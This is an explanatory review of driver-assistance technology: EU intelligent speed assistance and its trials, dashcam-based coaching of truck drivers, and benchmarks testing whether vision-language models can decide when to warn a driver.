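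The warning sound must start within six seconds if the car is just over the limit, and within three if it is 30% over. The rules also limit how long the sound lasts, to avoid annoying drivers, but this means drivers can easily wait for it to stop. Someone who drives at a steady 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone hears a sound after four seconds, for at most five seconds. The system need not sound again until the driver drops below the limit and exceeds it again, or enters a zone with a lower limit.

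The power limit does not time out. The driver overrides it by pressing the accelerator harder, and it stays suspended until, for example, the car slows to the speed limit again. Manufacturers may not require drivers to press the pedal to the floor to override it.

ISA can be easier to switch off than automatic emergency braking. The 2019 regulation allows drivers to switch off emergency braking only through a sequence of actions, but sets no such condition for ISA. Manufacturers may also add a button that silences a single warning.

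Manufacturers choose which form to fit. According to the introductory recitals of the European Commission's regulation, the permitted forms should be comparably safe and effective, but British research gives reason to doubt that they are.

### The Leeds trials

Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008) tested a power limiter that drivers could override in *ISA-UK Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, a study for Britain's Department for Transport. In Leeds and Leicestershire, 79 people each drove a modified Skoda for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four and off for the last. Lai and Carsten's *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver* dates the trials to 2004–2006.

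The cars found the speed limit from satellite positioning and a map. As a car approached the limit, the system compared the throttle the driver requested with the throttle needed to hold the limit, and sent the smaller value to the engine. If the car still went more than 2% over the limit, the system braked. Drivers could override the system by pressing a button on the steering wheel or flooring the pedal, and it resumed once they dropped below the limit.

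With the limiter on, drivers covered significantly less distance above the limit on roads with limits of 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph (48 to 113 km/h). The change was not significant on 20 mph roads, or on 60 mph roads, where drivers seldom sped. Speeds below the limit stayed about the same. In the final month, speeding returned to roughly its original level, so four months with the limiter had not created a lasting habit.

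The trials also showed signs of behavioural adaptation. On observed drives in the first trial, general driving improved, but drivers went through amber lights more often, perhaps to make up lost time. Drivers also began to rely on a vibration in the accelerator instead of checking the speedometer. The limiter let speed drift slightly over the limit before it reacted, so drivers could speed without knowing it.

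Drivers overrode the limiter most on 70 mph roads, and next most in 20 and 30 mph zones, where they were most likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists. Men, younger drivers and people who had said they intended to speed overrode it more than others. The limiter was therefore least effective for the drivers who most needed it, although speeding fell in every group.

### Advice compared with a limit on power

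Carsten and colleagues then predicted how injury crashes would change if every vehicle had one of three versions. The *advisory* version shows the limit and sounds an alert. The *voluntary* version is the limiter with an override, and the *mandatory* version has no override. They used three sets of published models of how speed affects crash risk, which produced these ranges:

| Speed limit | Advisory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
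|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | −2% to −4% | −20% to −35% | −48% to −63% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | −0.3% to −1.3% | −15% to −43% | −34% to −64% |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | −0.7% to −2.8% | −15% to −40% | −28% to −69% |
| 50 mph (80 km/h) | −2% to −4% | −2% to −16% | −28% |
| 60 mph (97 km/h) | −5% to −8% | −8% to −12% | −14% |
| 70 mph (113 km/h) | −3.5% | −9% | −18% |

The EU's light-and-sound option resembles the advisory version, and its power limit resembles the voluntary one. On 30 mph roads, the lowest estimate for the voluntary version is more than ten times the highest for the advisory version. If these predictions are even roughly right, the power limit would be much more effective in towns than the light-and-sound option. The difference is much smaller on 50 and 60 mph roads, and in one set of models the two versions are almost equal at 50 mph.

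The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because the percentages are predictions from speeds, not counts of crashes, and participants drove only the voluntary version. For the advisory version, Carsten and colleagues took the relative effect of advice and a limiter from the French LAVIA trial and applied it to their own data. For the mandatory version, they used the periods when drivers had not overridden the limiter. Drivers may have been more willing to accept the limit at those times than they would be if they had no choice.

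Carsten and Tate had earlier predicted, in *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, that a mandatory version would prevent 20% of injury accidents and 37% of fatal ones. They predicted reductions of 36% and 59% if the limits also adjusted to weather and conditions on the road network. EU law rules out both versions because drivers must remain able to exceed the limit.

### New York's city vehicles

New York City's Department of Citywide Administrative Services fitted about 500 municipal vehicles and school buses with a speed limiter that drivers cannot switch off. It stops a vehicle from accelerating further but does not brake. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) compared 270 of these vehicles with 270 similar ones that had no limiter, over 60 days before and 60 days after activation. It counted only time spent within 5 mph of the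 limit or above it, because a driver stuck in traffic has no chance to speed.

The share of that time spent more than 11 mph (18 km/h) over the limit fell from 3.17% to 1.14%, a drop of 64%. In the comparison vehicles it rose from 3.13% to 3.43%. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures from Leeds, at least for speed. The study did not measure crashes or test a version that only warned. DCAS commissioned the study and employed one of its authors.

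DCAS set most of the limiters to act only at 11 mph over the limit, to help drivers get used to them. Speeding below that threshold did not change. A driver in a 25 mph zone could still reach 36 mph, where a vehicle has about twice the energy it has at 25 mph. Among 130 vehicles with a record of speeding, time above the threshold fell by 49% in the first month, but time spent speeding below it rose slightly. The limiter seems to have reduced only the speeding it blocked. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest trying a threshold of 10% or 20% over the limit, which would be at most 5 mph over in a 25 mph zone.

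Drivers could press a button to suspend the limiter for 15 seconds. Streetsblog New York City's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reported that drivers in the first 50 vehicles did so hundreds of times in four months, and Cities Today gives the total as about 600 times in almost 215,000 km. That is about once every 360 km and a total of about two and a half hours of suspension, which is not much for 50 vehicles.

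The city also said that those vehicles had kept within the limit 99% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the system reduced speeding. Yahoodik and colleagues' figures imply that the vehicles in their larger study were within the 11 mph threshold for about 99.3% of driving time even before activation, mostly because traffic gave drivers few chances to speed.

London has had similar results with buses. Yahoodik and colleagues cite an evaluation by the city's transport authority, which found that a limiter cut the share of time spent speeding in 20 mph zones from 15% to 1% on one route and from 18% to 3% on another. Like New York's drivers, these drivers were driving their employers' vehicles for work. Private motorists can switch ISA off, so the results may not carry over to them. In New York, DCAS (2024) has announced plans to expand its programme to 2,100 vehicles.

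### When the limit is wrong

New York's limiters sometimes applied the wrong limit where one road runs above or beside another. DCAS staff had to correct the map by hand so that drivers would not need the override button. In the Leeds trials, drivers complained that the map put some limit changes in the wrong place, which could make the car brake unexpectedly.

How much an error matters depends on the form of feedback. If the system mistakes a 120 km/h motorway for an 80 km/h road, a light-and-sound warning makes a needless noise, while a power limiter starts to slow the car. EU rules let the limiter decelerate the car at up to 3 m/s², which would slow it from 120 to 80 km/h in under four seconds unless the driver pressed harder on the accelerator. The more effective forms therefore need more accurate speed-limit readings, but the EU's accuracy threshold is the same for all of them.

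Errors in the speed limit also make a larger share of alerts false for careful drivers than for fast ones. Suppose the system has the right limit for 90% of the distance, one that is too low for 5% and one that is too high for 5%, and that drivers stay close to the true limit when they are not exceeding it. For someone who speeds over 20% of the distance, the system reports speeding on 23 km in every 100 and is wrong on about 4 of them. For someone who speeds over only 1%, it reports speeding on about 6 km and is wrong on about 5. A careful driver could therefore be right to complain that most alerts are false, even if a safety campaigner is also right that most alerts overall are correct.

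### Stronger systems or fewer alerts

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, wants manufacturers to do more than the law requires. Its *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021) calls systems that cut engine power the most effective and most appreciated. The trials support the claim that these systems are the most effective, at least in their effect on speed.

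The evidence on ISA's popularity is mixed. Yahoodik and colleagues cite an IIHS survey of 1,802 American drivers, in which 64% found a warning-only system acceptable, compared with 52% for one that prevents speeding and 50% for a pedal that pushes back. Most had probably never driven with any of these. In the Leeds trials, satisfaction dipped at first and then rose as drivers gained experience. By the end, 62% approved of fitting ISA to all new vehicles and 56% approved of making every driver use it. But these drivers had volunteered, and people who disliked the idea may have stayed away.

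Yahoodik and colleagues describe a set of British interviews in which about three-quarters of organisations, from police to vehicle manufacturers, favoured ISA. Concerns raised in the interviews included technical inaccuracy, complexity and reduced control for the driver. New York's experience shows that the concern about accuracy is reasonable.

The objection that ISA is paternalistic is weaker against the EU rule, because all four forms let the driver exceed the speed limit. In Leeds, drivers' sense of control over whether they sped did not change, perhaps because the limiter was easy to override. The objection is stronger against a version that drivers could not override, though speed limits also protect people outside the car, who have no say in how fast it goes.

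The effect of ISA depends largely on how many drivers switch it off. In a small British study before the Leeds trials, drivers had to turn the limiter back on every time the speed limit changed, and they used it less on their second drive than on their first. Carsten and colleagues therefore made the limiter in the Leeds trials come on by default. This supports the EU's requirement that ISA switch back on each time the car is started, although two drives are thin evidence.

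Manufacturers have to report how much people drive with ISA on and off, separately for each form of feedback, and how often drivers override it. National authorities had to pass these figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years from July 2024. By 7 July 2027 the Commission must report on how reliable ISA is and how often it gets the limit wrong in real driving, and it may propose changes to the law.

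## Camera-based coaching of truck and delivery drivers

Many truck and delivery companies use dashboard cameras that give feedback to the driver and, unlike speed assistance, also report to a manager, who may talk to the driver about an incident days later. *Dual-Facing Dashcams Gain Traction in 2025 Safety Survey* (Lockridge, 2025) reports that trucking fleets are investing more in cameras that face both the road and the cab, though many had hesitated to film their drivers.

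### From a camera to a conversation

A typical unit sits behind the windscreen, with one lens facing the road and one facing the driver. Older units save video only when a motion sensor registers a jolt. The DriveCam recorder that Hickman and Hanowski (2011) tested in *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors* responded to forces of about 0.5 g, equivalent to braking at roughly 5 m/s². It saved video from eight seconds before the jolt to four seconds after. A driver who texted without braking or swerving hard would not have triggered the recorder.

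Newer units also analyse the video on board. The software detects tailgating by dividing the distance to the vehicle ahead by the truck's speed. A truck travelling 20 m behind a car at 80 km/h is 0.9 seconds behind it, less than the 1.5 seconds an attentive driver may need to react. The software detects phone use by classifying images of the driver's head and hands. If either behaviour continues for longer than a set time, the unit plays a spoken alert and uploads a clip. Some newer models, trained on dashcam video, try to predict collisions directly.

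Reviewers or software then score the clip. In DriveCam's scheme, driving without a seat belt scored 3, and a near-crash while unbelted and on the phone scored 11. Clips scoring 5 or more usually went to a manager to discuss with the driver. Collisions scored 0 because DriveCam's staff did not assess them, for fear of creating legal liability for its clients. *Comprehensive Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Driver Monitoring* (Yang, Ridgeway and colleagues, 2024) describes an online portal where managers see such events and a scorecard for each driver.

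Monash University's *World-first study tests distraction and fatigue in drivers* describes a camera system that sounds an alarm and vibrates the seat when the driver shows signs of fatigue. The system also alerts a monitoring centre immediately, so the company can contact the driver during the trip. Most operators that use this technology alert both the driver and the company, according to *Fatigue and Distraction Detection Technology*, a guide from the NHVR, Australia's heavy-vehicle regulator.

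### Watching, alerting and coaching

When a fleet installs a camera-based coaching system, three things change at once: drivers know they are being recorded, they get alerts, and managers coach them. Each change could improve driving on its own, and which effect a study isolates depends on what it compares.

| Comparison | What it can isolate |
|---|---|
| No camera and a silent camera | Being watched, if researchers measure driving in some other way, such as crash records |
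| A silent camera and a camera with alerts | The alert |
| Alerts alone and alerts with coaching | The coaching |
| The year before and the year after installation | Nothing: all three effects are mixed with anything else that changed |

A control group that goes through the same weeks without the change is also necessary, because traffic, weather and company policy change too.

### Two trucking companies

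Hickman and Hanowski compared recording alone with recording plus alerts and coaching. Their full report, *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, 2010), covers 17 weeks of ordinary deliveries at two American carriers. For the first four weeks, the recorders gave no alerts and managers could not see the clips. For the next 13 weeks, a light flashed when the unit recorded an event, and managers coached drivers. DriveCam's own staff reviewed and scored the video.

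At Carrier A, a long-haul company, 36 drivers completed the study, and their recorded events fell 38%, from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles (16,000 km). At Carrier B, a short-haul company, 41 drivers completed it, and their rate fell 52%, from 4.0 to 1.9. Severe events also fell, but there were too few for a statistically significant result. The recorders captured only seven collisions, so the study can't show whether crashes decreased.

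Even the main result is weaker than it looks. The study had no control group, and the reported p-values, 0.046 and 0.03, come from one-sided tests, which count only improvement as evidence. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, putting both above the usual limit of 0.05.

A further problem is that Carrier B's recorded improvement came entirely from seat belts. Drivers were unbelted in 49 of the 65 events in the silent phase and in 31 of the 117 in the longer second phase. Events without a belt violation rose from about 1.0 to 1.4 per 10,000 miles. Following too closely more than doubled, though from only five events.

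Drivers at Carrier B also blocked the camera that faced them. Reviewers found 2 events with a blocked camera in the silent phase and 276 after coaching began. They could still see tailgating in those clips, but not a missing seat belt or a phone. About 130 additional countable events in the second phase would have erased the carrier's improvement. The report acknowledges that the "high rate of sabotage casts some doubt" on this result.

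Coaching at Carrier B was poor. Of 14 coached drivers who answered a questionnaire, only one said that a manager had shown them the video, and the talks took place an average of ten days after the event. Feedback was usually a general message to all drivers, such as a reminder to wear seat belts. Any real improvement was therefore not caused by proper coaching.

At Carrier A, where managers mostly followed the coaching instructions, events fell by 42% among the 13 drivers who had reviewed a video with a manager and by 34% among the other 23. The two reductions are close, and the study did not show that they differ. The report nevertheless cites the result as evidence of the power of video, because only the 42% reduction was statistically significant.

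### Coaching did more than a warning light

*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016), a study led by the US workplace safety institute NIOSH, compared warning lights alone with warning lights plus coaching. The researchers installed cameras in 315 vehicles at 20 sites of two companies, one delivering goods to shops and the other servicing oil and gas fields. One group of sites had the lights alone first and then the lights with coaching, a second had them in the opposite order, and a control group had neither lights nor coaching. The researchers randomised the oil and gas sites but not the delivery sites. Every group had cameras and saw weekly charts of its site's overall performance, so the comparison excludes most of the effect of being watched.

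To measure risky driving, the researchers sampled one clip per vehicle per day and checked whether it showed a serious problem, such as texting or running a stop sign. They compared the *odds*, the number of risky clips divided by the number of other clips. Relative to the control group's change from its own baseline, the odds fell by 48% with lights and coaching and by 14% with lights alone. The 14% drop was not statistically significant. Lights with coaching also reduced the odds significantly more than lights alone.

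The size of the coaching effect is less certain than its direction. Pooling the raw counts from all the sites gives a reduction of about 28% relative to the control group, well below the 48% from the statistical model. The share of risky clips also fell in the control group, from 12.6% to 9.8%, so a study without a control group would have overstated the system's effect.

The advantage in overall risky driving lasted after the feedback stopped, unlike the effect of the Leeds speed limiters. The advantage in seat-belt use did not last. Bell and colleagues could not observe the coaching sessions, so they could not tell whether drivers responded to the advice, the video or the prospect of another meeting with their supervisor.

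The lights in this study responded only to harsh manoeuvres, while many of the risky clips involved phones or missed stop signs. Bell and colleagues suggest that the lights might show a larger effect if researchers counted only manoeuvres. A modern camera that names the behaviour aloud could also work better, so the weak result for lights does not establish how well spoken alerts work.

### Alarms for tired drivers

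Alarms have worked better against fatigue. NRMA's *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), an article from an Australian motoring organisation that also sells driver training, summarises a randomised trial that compared fleet drivers' performance with and without alarms from fatigue-detection devices. Alarms from Guardian, a camera system made by Seeing Machines, were associated with 55% fewer fatigue events, 48% less hard braking and 34% less hard cornering. Optalert, another device, cut serious drowsiness by more than half, and its users took more naps. Switching on the cars' own lane departure warnings brought no improvement.

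This is stronger evidence that an alert works than a before-and-after study can give, and hard braking is a separate measure from the eye closures that set off the alarm. The result may differ from Bell and colleagues' because drivers holding a phone know it without a warning light, while drivers whose eyes are closing may not realise how tired they are.

Fatigue alarms seem to work better when the company is also notified. Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) summarises a 2017 study of Guardian in an Australian freight fleet. Compared with a silent period, alarms alone cut fatigue events by 66%, and alarms combined with notifying the company cut them by 94%. The study compared successive periods without a control group, and the fleet already had an extensive safety programme. The company could also tell drivers to rest or replace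 them, so the extra benefit may come as much from taking tired drivers off the road as from changing how they drive.

### Recent trials and vendors' figures

Software can now write coaching messages for drivers. *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes systems in the United Kingdom and Nigeria that turn driving data into written tips and reports. In one of the two field tests, which had 54 drivers, unsafe events per kilometre fell by 19.4%, and 43 drivers improved. Neither test directly compared feedback designs. There was also no comparison group of drivers who received no messages, so the fall could partly reflect other changes over the same weeks.

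A larger American study is under way. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research body, collected safety records until July 2026 from fleets that use driver-facing cameras (ATRI, 2026). Its *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* covers the year before installation and the year after it. ATRI also announced a separate survey of fleets without cameras. Comparing the two groups could help show the combined effect of cameras and coaching, but fleets that choose cameras may differ from those that don't. The study can isolate the effect of coaching only if fleets with the same cameras coach differently.

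Vendors tend to report more impressive figures. Overdrive's *Study touts benefits of in-cab camera system with paired driver training* reports that DriveCam cut severe events by 75.5%, and quotes a vice president of Lytx, the system's vendor. In the original study, that figure applies only to the 13 drivers at Carrier A who reviewed a video, and it was not statistically significant. Lytx has also told Heavy Duty Trucking that about 30% of drivers in a new fleet often go without a seat belt, and that its programme usually brings compliance to nearly 100%. In Bell and colleagues' study, the share of clips with someone unbelted fell from 21% to 14% during coaching.

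### When the score becomes the target

Drivers can improve a score without becoming safer. Bell and colleagues report that drivers learn to "drive softer", avoiding the jolts that trigger the recorder while perhaps still using a phone. They also recount an earlier study of ambulance crews, in which drivers may have fastened their seat belts behind their backs so that the sensor would register them as buckled. The recorder's vendor normally adjusted the trigger over time to keep producing clips, and said that this avoided overstating drivers' improvement. With these adjustments, a driver's clip count may not fall even when the driving gets smoother. Bell and colleagues used a fixed trigger for their own measurements.

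*Advanced System Testing Utilizing a Data Acquisition System on the Highways* (2016), a report for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, describes a test of a monitor without video that warned truck drivers about speeding, harsh driving and missing seat belts. The monitor recorded a speeding or belt violation only if the driver failed to correct it in time. In the first two weeks with feedback, speeding violations fell by 37% and belt violations by 56%. But the researchers, using their own cameras and sensors, found no reduction in safety-critical events, such as near-crashes and drifting out of the lane. The violation counts were therefore a misleading guide to how often drivers got into dangerous situations, although slower driving and belt use can still make a crash less harmful.

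Errors in a driver's score matter more when the score affects pay. The monitor in that test was wrong about 14% of speeding violations. In Bell and colleagues' study, 55% of the usable clips showed no risky behaviour, although the trigger was more sensitive than in commercial use. A company that penalised drivers for every jolt without reviewing the clips would therefore punish many who had done nothing risky, including some who had braked hard to avoid someone else's mistake.

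In 2021 the news site Vice reported that some drivers for Amazon's delivery contractors had lost standing or bonuses because cameras made by Netradyne flagged harmless events, such as another car cutting in front or a glance at a side mirror. Amazon defended the cameras as a safety measure and said that accidents had fallen by 48% in a pilot. Both accounts could be true, because a system may reduce crashes overall and still penalise individual drivers unfairly. Amazon's figure does not show how much of the reduction came from alerts, coaching or fear of losing pay.

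Unfair alerts can also undermine the safety benefit. *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* (Hazarika, Scott and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 managers and follow-up conversations with drivers. It reports that drivers can become numb to constant alerts and may avoid systems that seem intrusive or poorly suited to real driving, and that video can settle disputes about what happened if managers use it to teach. Interviews can explain why a programme works in one fleet and fails in another, but they can't measure how many crashes it prevents.

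### Privacy and the law

Cameras in long-haul trucks raise privacy concerns because drivers often sleep in their cabs. Heavy Duty Trucking describes an ATRI survey in which drivers gave driver-facing cameras their lowest marks for protecting privacy. Some drivers said that managers had discussed footage of them off duty, though ATRI called such cases rare. Drivers who had been through litigation that used the footage were more positive about the cameras, which can support a driver's account of a crash. However, in *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, an interview study on truck driver fatigue, none of the participants raised privacy concerns when discussing electronic monitoring.

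EU law treats a car's built-in warnings differently from a fleet's cameras. The regulation that made speed assistance compulsory also requires drowsiness and distraction warnings, but it forbids those systems to share their data with third parties. They can alert a driver but cannot send a clip to a manager, so a fleet that wants to coach drivers needs separate equipment. The General Data Protection Regulation covers that equipment and restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as dismissal. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but fatigue alarms remain legal because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion.

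In the United States, many of the rules on camera-based coaching vary by state. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get written consent before they collect scans of a person's face geometry, which can include scans by a camera that analyses a driver's face. This requirement does not apply to filming the road or coaching drivers about tailgating.

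## Vision-language models that decide when to warn

The cameras in delivery vans look for a fixed list of behaviours, such as tailgating or holding a phone. A vision-language model, which takes in images or video and text and answers in text, could in principle watch for anything a driver can describe. In mid-2026 Google showed a feature in a Volvo EX60 that lets its Gemini assistant use the car's camera to answer the driver's questions about things outside.

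Gemini looks at the road only when the driver asks, so it might help with a confusing sign but can't point out a cyclist the driver hasn't noticed. To warn the driver, a model has to watch the road all the time and decide for itself when to speak. *DriveStreamBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's map service AMAP, tests whether current models can do this and concludes that they are "not yet ready".

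### One decision a second

In DriveStreamBench, the model first receives an instruction in ordinary English, such as a request to say when the car in front starts moving. It then receives video from a front-facing camera, two frames at a time, and after each second of video it must answer either "alert" or "no reply". It has no access to later frames or the length of the clip, so it can't wait for the outcome before answering.

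The main score covers five kinds of event:

- the car ahead starts moving from a standstill
- the car ahead brakes
- the traffic light changes
- a car in the next lane cuts in
- a pedestrian or cyclist starts to cross

The sixth kind is a person or vehicle suddenly appearing from behind an obstruction. The researchers excluded it from the training material and the main score to test how models handle something new.

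Clips for the five main events come from nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives for self-driving research. The test set has 1,949 clips, mostly between 15 and 30 seconds long, and the event happens in only 477 of them. Many of the other 1,472 show something that could be mistaken for the event, such as a pedestrian walking beside the road without crossing or a light changing for a different lane.

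An alert counts only if it falls within a two-second window. For braking, traffic lights, cars setting off and sudden appearances, the window opens when the event begins, because an earlier alert would announce something that hasn't happened yet. Cut-ins and crossings develop gradually, so their window runs from one second before the reference time to one second after it. Three people independently marked the time of each event, rarely differing by more than half a second, and a senior annotator set the final time.

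Only the model's first alert in a clip counts. If that alert comes too early, the clip is a miss even if the model alerts again at the right moment, because the driver has already been interrupted.

### Why constant alerts and constant silence score zero

Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure here for the same reason as in the collision-warning arithmetic. A model that never alerted would be right about 1,472 of the 1,949 clips, or 76%. DriveStreamBench instead uses a score called AlertScore:

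AlertScore = 2 × H × N / (H + N)

*H* is the share of event clips in which the model alerts inside the window. *N* is the share of clips without an event in which it stays silent throughout. The formula is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower one. A model with an *H* of 60% and an *N* of 90% scores 72%.

A model that never alerts has *N* = 100% but scores zero, because *H* = 0 makes the product in the numerator zero. A model that alerts in the first second of every clip also scores zero, because *N* = 0, even though it hits 5.3% of the events by luck. An ordinary average would have given the silent model 50%.

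Wang and colleagues also checked whether a model could do well by guessing when events tend to happen. They tested a program that saw no video, giving it the typical event times from the training clips and even telling it which clips contained an event. It scored 9.9%.

### Recognising a scene and knowing when to speak

The researchers computed AlertScore for each of the five events and averaged the results. Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest of the four freely downloadable Alibaba models they tested, scored 41.7%. They also trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model from the same family on 5,003 similar clips and on simpler questions about driving scenes, which raised its score from 30.3% to 72.3%. People scored 91.2%.

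The simpler questions help locate the problem. Some ask what is in a single frame, such as whether there is a traffic light. Some ask how things in the frame relate to the driver's own car, such as whether a vehicle is in the driver's lane. Others show a short clip and ask whether an event has just happened.

| Model | What is in the frame | How it relates to the car | Whether an event happened | Alerting |
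|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 92.5% | 77.4% | 29.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 93.1% | 84.4% | 43.5% | 30.3% |
| Trained 8B model | 96.6% | 94.1% | 90.0% | 72.3% |

The smallest model recognises what is in a frame as well as the largest does, yet is almost useless at alerting. The columns use different measures, and most of the single-frame questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of those right. Even so, the pattern explains why impressive results on a photograph are little evidence that a model can warn well. A photograph can show brake lights, but to detect that they have just come on, the model has to compare the current frame with earlier ones. It then has to warn the driver once, at the right second.

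Some of the timely alerts were probably luck. When the researchers gave credit for an alert only if the model also answered the matching question about the clip correctly, the untrained 8B model's score fell from 30.3% to 23.6%, while the trained model's score fell by only 1.4 points.

Scores also varied greatly between events:

| Event | Qwen3-VL-32B | Trained 8B model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
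| Car ahead starts | 36.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| Car ahead brakes | 20.1% | 67.4% | 92.1% |
| Traffic light changes | 77.6% | 88.6% | 98.0% |
| Car cuts in | 8.9% | 31.0% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crosses | 65.9% | 83.2% | 85.7% |
| Sudden appearance (not in the average) | 63.1% | 46.2% | 87.8% |

The trained model did best on cars setting off and traffic lights changing, where an alert is mostly a convenience for someone waiting at a junction. It did much worse on braking and cut-ins, which can lead directly to a crash. Cut-ins are rare in nuPlan, so the model had only 54 examples to learn from, compared with about 300 for each of the other event types. Alerts for cut-ins are also hard to time. In one clip a car cut in at 7 seconds; the untrained 8B model alerted at 18 seconds and the trained one never did.

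### GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

The researchers tested two commercial models separately, on clips cut to at most 15 seconds to limit cost. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 53.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.3%. On the same short clips, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 43.1% and the trained model 72.4%.

Gemini's low score came mainly from false alerts. It caught 39.0% of events in time, slightly more than Qwen3-VL-32B, but stayed silent in only 25.3% of the clips where nothing happened. GPT-5.4 caught 47.7% and stayed silent in 84.6%. Gemini and GPT-5.4 both scored close to zero on cut-ins. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Leaving it on might have improved the answers but would have slowed them down. Both companies have since released newer models, so these scores indicate how hard the task is more than what the best models can do now.

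Qwen3-VL-32B gave a false alert in about 37% of the full-length clips without an event, which typically last around 20 seconds. By a rough estimate, a driver who had asked about a single kind of event would hear more than 60 false alerts an hour at that rate, and about six at the trained model's rate of 3.5%. The number should be lower on real roads, because many of the clips were chosen to be confusing, but a driver would probably want the assistant to watch for more than one kind of event, which would raise it.

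### Events the model has not practised

The trained model's results give little support for the appeal of a vision-language model, which is that the driver can ask for anything. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the 8B model on alerts for four of the five events and tested it on the fifth. Whichever event they left out, the model scored no more than 2.0% on it. It mostly gave no alert, although it had learned to respond to four other similarly worded instructions.

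The results were similar for sudden appearances, where the trained model scored 46.2% and the larger, untrained Qwen3-VL-32B scored 63.1%. The trained model stayed silent in 97.3% of the clips without an event but caught only 30.3% of the appearances in time. The larger model stayed silent in 63.7% of those clips and caught 62.6% of the appearances. Training on the benchmark seems to have taught the model when to alert for particular events and to usually stay silent about everything else. A developer could train it on more events, but a system that needs hundreds of examples of each one is closer to an ordinary collision warning than to an assistant that follows instructions.

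Even the 72.3% may be too high, because the training and test clips, though different, can come from the same recorded drives, routes and neighbourhoods. A fairer test of a product would use roads that are not in the training data.

### What the benchmark leaves out

DriveStreamBench measures time in the video and does not count the time the model takes to compute its answer. On data-centre processors, Qwen3-VL-32B took a median of 0.93 seconds per decision, and one decision in twenty took about two seconds or more. The delay grew during a clip because the model kept all earlier frames in memory. By the 21st decision, its median time so far had passed one second, so it was starting to fall behind the video. Keeping only recent frames could prevent this, but the researchers did not test that.

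The two-second window is also long for a safety warning. In the earlier example, two cars are travelling 30 m apart at 100 km/h, and they collide 2.9 seconds after the front car starts braking at 7 m/s². An alert at the end of the window would count as a complete success but would leave the driver only 0.9 seconds, less than a 1.5-second reaction time. With a one-second window, the trained model's share of timely hits falls from 62.0% to 49.7%.

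The human score of 91.2% comes from 24 licensed drivers who watched clips on a monitor and pressed a key when they saw the event. They knew what to look for and had nothing else to do, so their score shows that the task is possible from the video alone, but it doesn't measure how well people notice things while driving. Because no driver took part in the model tests, the benchmark also cannot show whether an alert would help a driver who had missed the event or annoy one who had already seen it.

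### Silent, observe or alert

An assistant could instead watch for danger in general, without instructions from the driver. *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes such a system, VLAlert, developed at the University of South Florida. Besides staying silent or issuing an alert, VLAlert can choose to "observe" when a scene looks risky but unclear. The driver then hears nothing, and the system changes which frames it examines next.

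Once a second, VLAlert uses eight frames to choose between "silent", "observe" and "alert". Its previous choice determines how much time the frames cover. After "silent", they cover a longer period to give context. After "observe", they cover a medium period, and after "alert", a short one to capture fast movement.

A version of Qwen3-VL-4B first writes a few words of safety evidence about each frame, for example that a truck ahead is braking and the gap is closing. Two small networks then use the model's internal signals for those words. One estimates the danger, and the other also uses that estimate and the previous decision to choose among the three options. Moving directly from "silent" to "alert" requires an estimated alert probability above 60%. The driver hears an alert only after two "alert" decisions in a row, and the system then holds back any new alert for three seconds.

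This last rule is the stricter threshold from the opening calculation, with the same drawback. When a hazard suddenly appears, it may be up to a second before the next decision. Processing then takes 0.18 seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, and the confirming decision comes a second later. The driver therefore hears the alert between about 1.2 and 2.2 seconds after the hazard appears, even if the system judges it correctly at once. In the example of a driver approaching a stopped car at 120 km/h, there was 0.6 seconds to spare. To warn in time, VLAlert depends on hazards building up over several seconds.

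The "observe" option, which lets the system wait for more evidence, helped only slightly. The researchers retrained the decision network without it, counting "observe" moments as either silent or alert. Average precision, which measures how well the system ranked dangerous seconds above safe ones, was 0.184 with the option and 0.175 or 0.179 without it.

### What DAUS rewards

To compare systems, Wang and colleagues devised the Driver-Aware Utility Score, or DAUS:

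DAUS = (M × R × P × U)^(1/4)

*M* measures how well a system's danger scores rank risky moments at different times before an accident. *R* is recall, the share of videos with an event in which the system alerts at all. *P* is precision, the share of alerting seconds that fall within the five seconds before an event. *U* is the average warning time as a fraction of the target and cannot exceed 1.

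The validation set has 1,219 dashcam videos, of which 794 contain a crash or another dangerous event. VLAlert had the highest DAUS of the six systems tested, 0.4878, compared with 0.4752 for Open-BADAS, a specialised collision predictor. VLAlert's recall was 0.884, so it alerted in about 702 of the 794 videos, and its precision was 0.188.

DAUS multiplies four terms, so a system that never alerts scores zero. But because it takes the fourth root of the product, halving the precision lowers the score by only 16%. DAUS also lacks AlertScore's penalty for constant alerting. The published figures imply that about 12% of the seconds in the validation set fall within five seconds of an event, so a system that alerted every second would have a precision of about 0.12 and a recall of 1. If its average warning time reached the target and it had the same *M* as VLAlert, its DAUS would be about 0.49,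 the same as VLAlert's.

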